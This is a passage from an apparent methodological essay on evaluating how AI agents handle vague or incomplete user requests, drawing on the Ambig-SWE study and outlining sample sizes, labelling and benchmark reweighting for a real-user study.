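Omissions may do more harm in software work because an agent can spend a long time on the wrong fix. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 bug reports and feature requests that human annotators had judged sufficiently detailed. GPT-4o shortened each into a vague summary. Agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

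All six models did worst with the summary alone and best with the full report. Asking questions improved results by up to 74% over the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance this way, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The models were required to ask questions in this condition, and they hardly ever asked any without an explicit instruction.

These summaries differ from the vague reports that real users write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with reports that annotators had marked as underspecified, and found that the real ones contained more code, error messages, steps to reproduce the problem, and half-finished sentences. GPT-4o had removed much of what a developer would paste in. With a real report, an agent might need to ask fewer questions, or it might have to work out which of the pasted details matter.

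They decided against testing agents on the real vague reports because nobody had written complete versions of them. Without those, they could not tell whether an agent had done better because it resolved the omission or for some other reason. User logs also lack complete versions of the users' requests.

The error rate affects this study's results too. In a second experiment, agents received full reports and vague summaries equally often and could choose whether to ask questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so it was right half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, with moderate encouragement to ask, did so for 91% of the summaries and 24% of the full reports, for an accuracy of 84%. If only 20% of reports were vague, Qwen's accuracy would rise to 80% and Claude's would fall to 79%, putting Qwen slightly ahead even though it would miss every vague report. Accuracy treats an unnecessary question and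 a missed one as equally bad, but few developers would see them that way if a missed question led an agent to spend an hour on the wrong bug.

### What a score for real users would need

To measure how well a model serves a real population, researchers have to start with a sample of that population. They should sample users and not only requests, because heavy users write a large share of any log and tend to repeat their habits. The sample also has to include clear requests, because researchers can't calculate an error rate without them.

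They then have to know what each user wanted. A private note written by the user before the request would serve the same purpose as the full bug report in *Ambig-SWE*. Some notes will be incomplete, but a labeller who can read about Ana's wheelchair might notice that her request didn't mention it.

Several people should label each request independently and be able to record more than one fault. The researchers should report how well the labelers agreed before any discussion. Checking is useful even with generated data. Eight annotators who reviewed 504 conversations for *Knowing When Not to Answer* found a systematic flaw in the labels. Some conversations were labeled incomplete only because the user had not yet confirmed something that anyone would assume. The researchers corrected the labels and dropped 81 conversations.

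The required sample is large but feasible. Estimating a share of 56% to within 5 points takes about 380 independent faulty requests. If each user contributes five and their errors are correlated at 0.1, as assumed earlier for NoisyToolBench, the design effect is 1.4 and the study needs about 530 faulty requests from 106 users. With an error rate of 20%, each user would have to make about 25 requests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people for their τ-bench study, so a study could recruit enough participants. Measuring rarer types and combinations of faults would require a larger sample.

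Once researchers know the share of each error type, they can reweight an existing benchmark instead of building a new one. They should report the reweighted score with the uncertainty from both the benchmark and the shares. For DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.73, having only 50 items per error type adds about 7 points of uncertainty in either direction, and estimating the shares from volunteers adds about 3. Together these give a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.81. Here, adding test items would narrow the interval more than adding volunteers.

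Reweighting also assumes that the benchmark's examples of each type are as hard as the real ones. A model that asks what time to set an alarm may not ask about stairs, though both omissions count as missing information. Weights can't correct for this difference in difficulty, or supply a score for a type the benchmark leaves out, such as contradictory requests, which NoisyToolBench omits. Researchers can reduce the difficulty problem by dividing types more finely, for example by whether a tool's documentation lists the missing detail, and by checking the reweighted prediction against the model's results on a small set of real requests.

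Different services will still need to weight the error types differently. A travel company and a software firm could both use the same benchmark if its designers published the score and the number of items for each error type, along with the score on clear requests.
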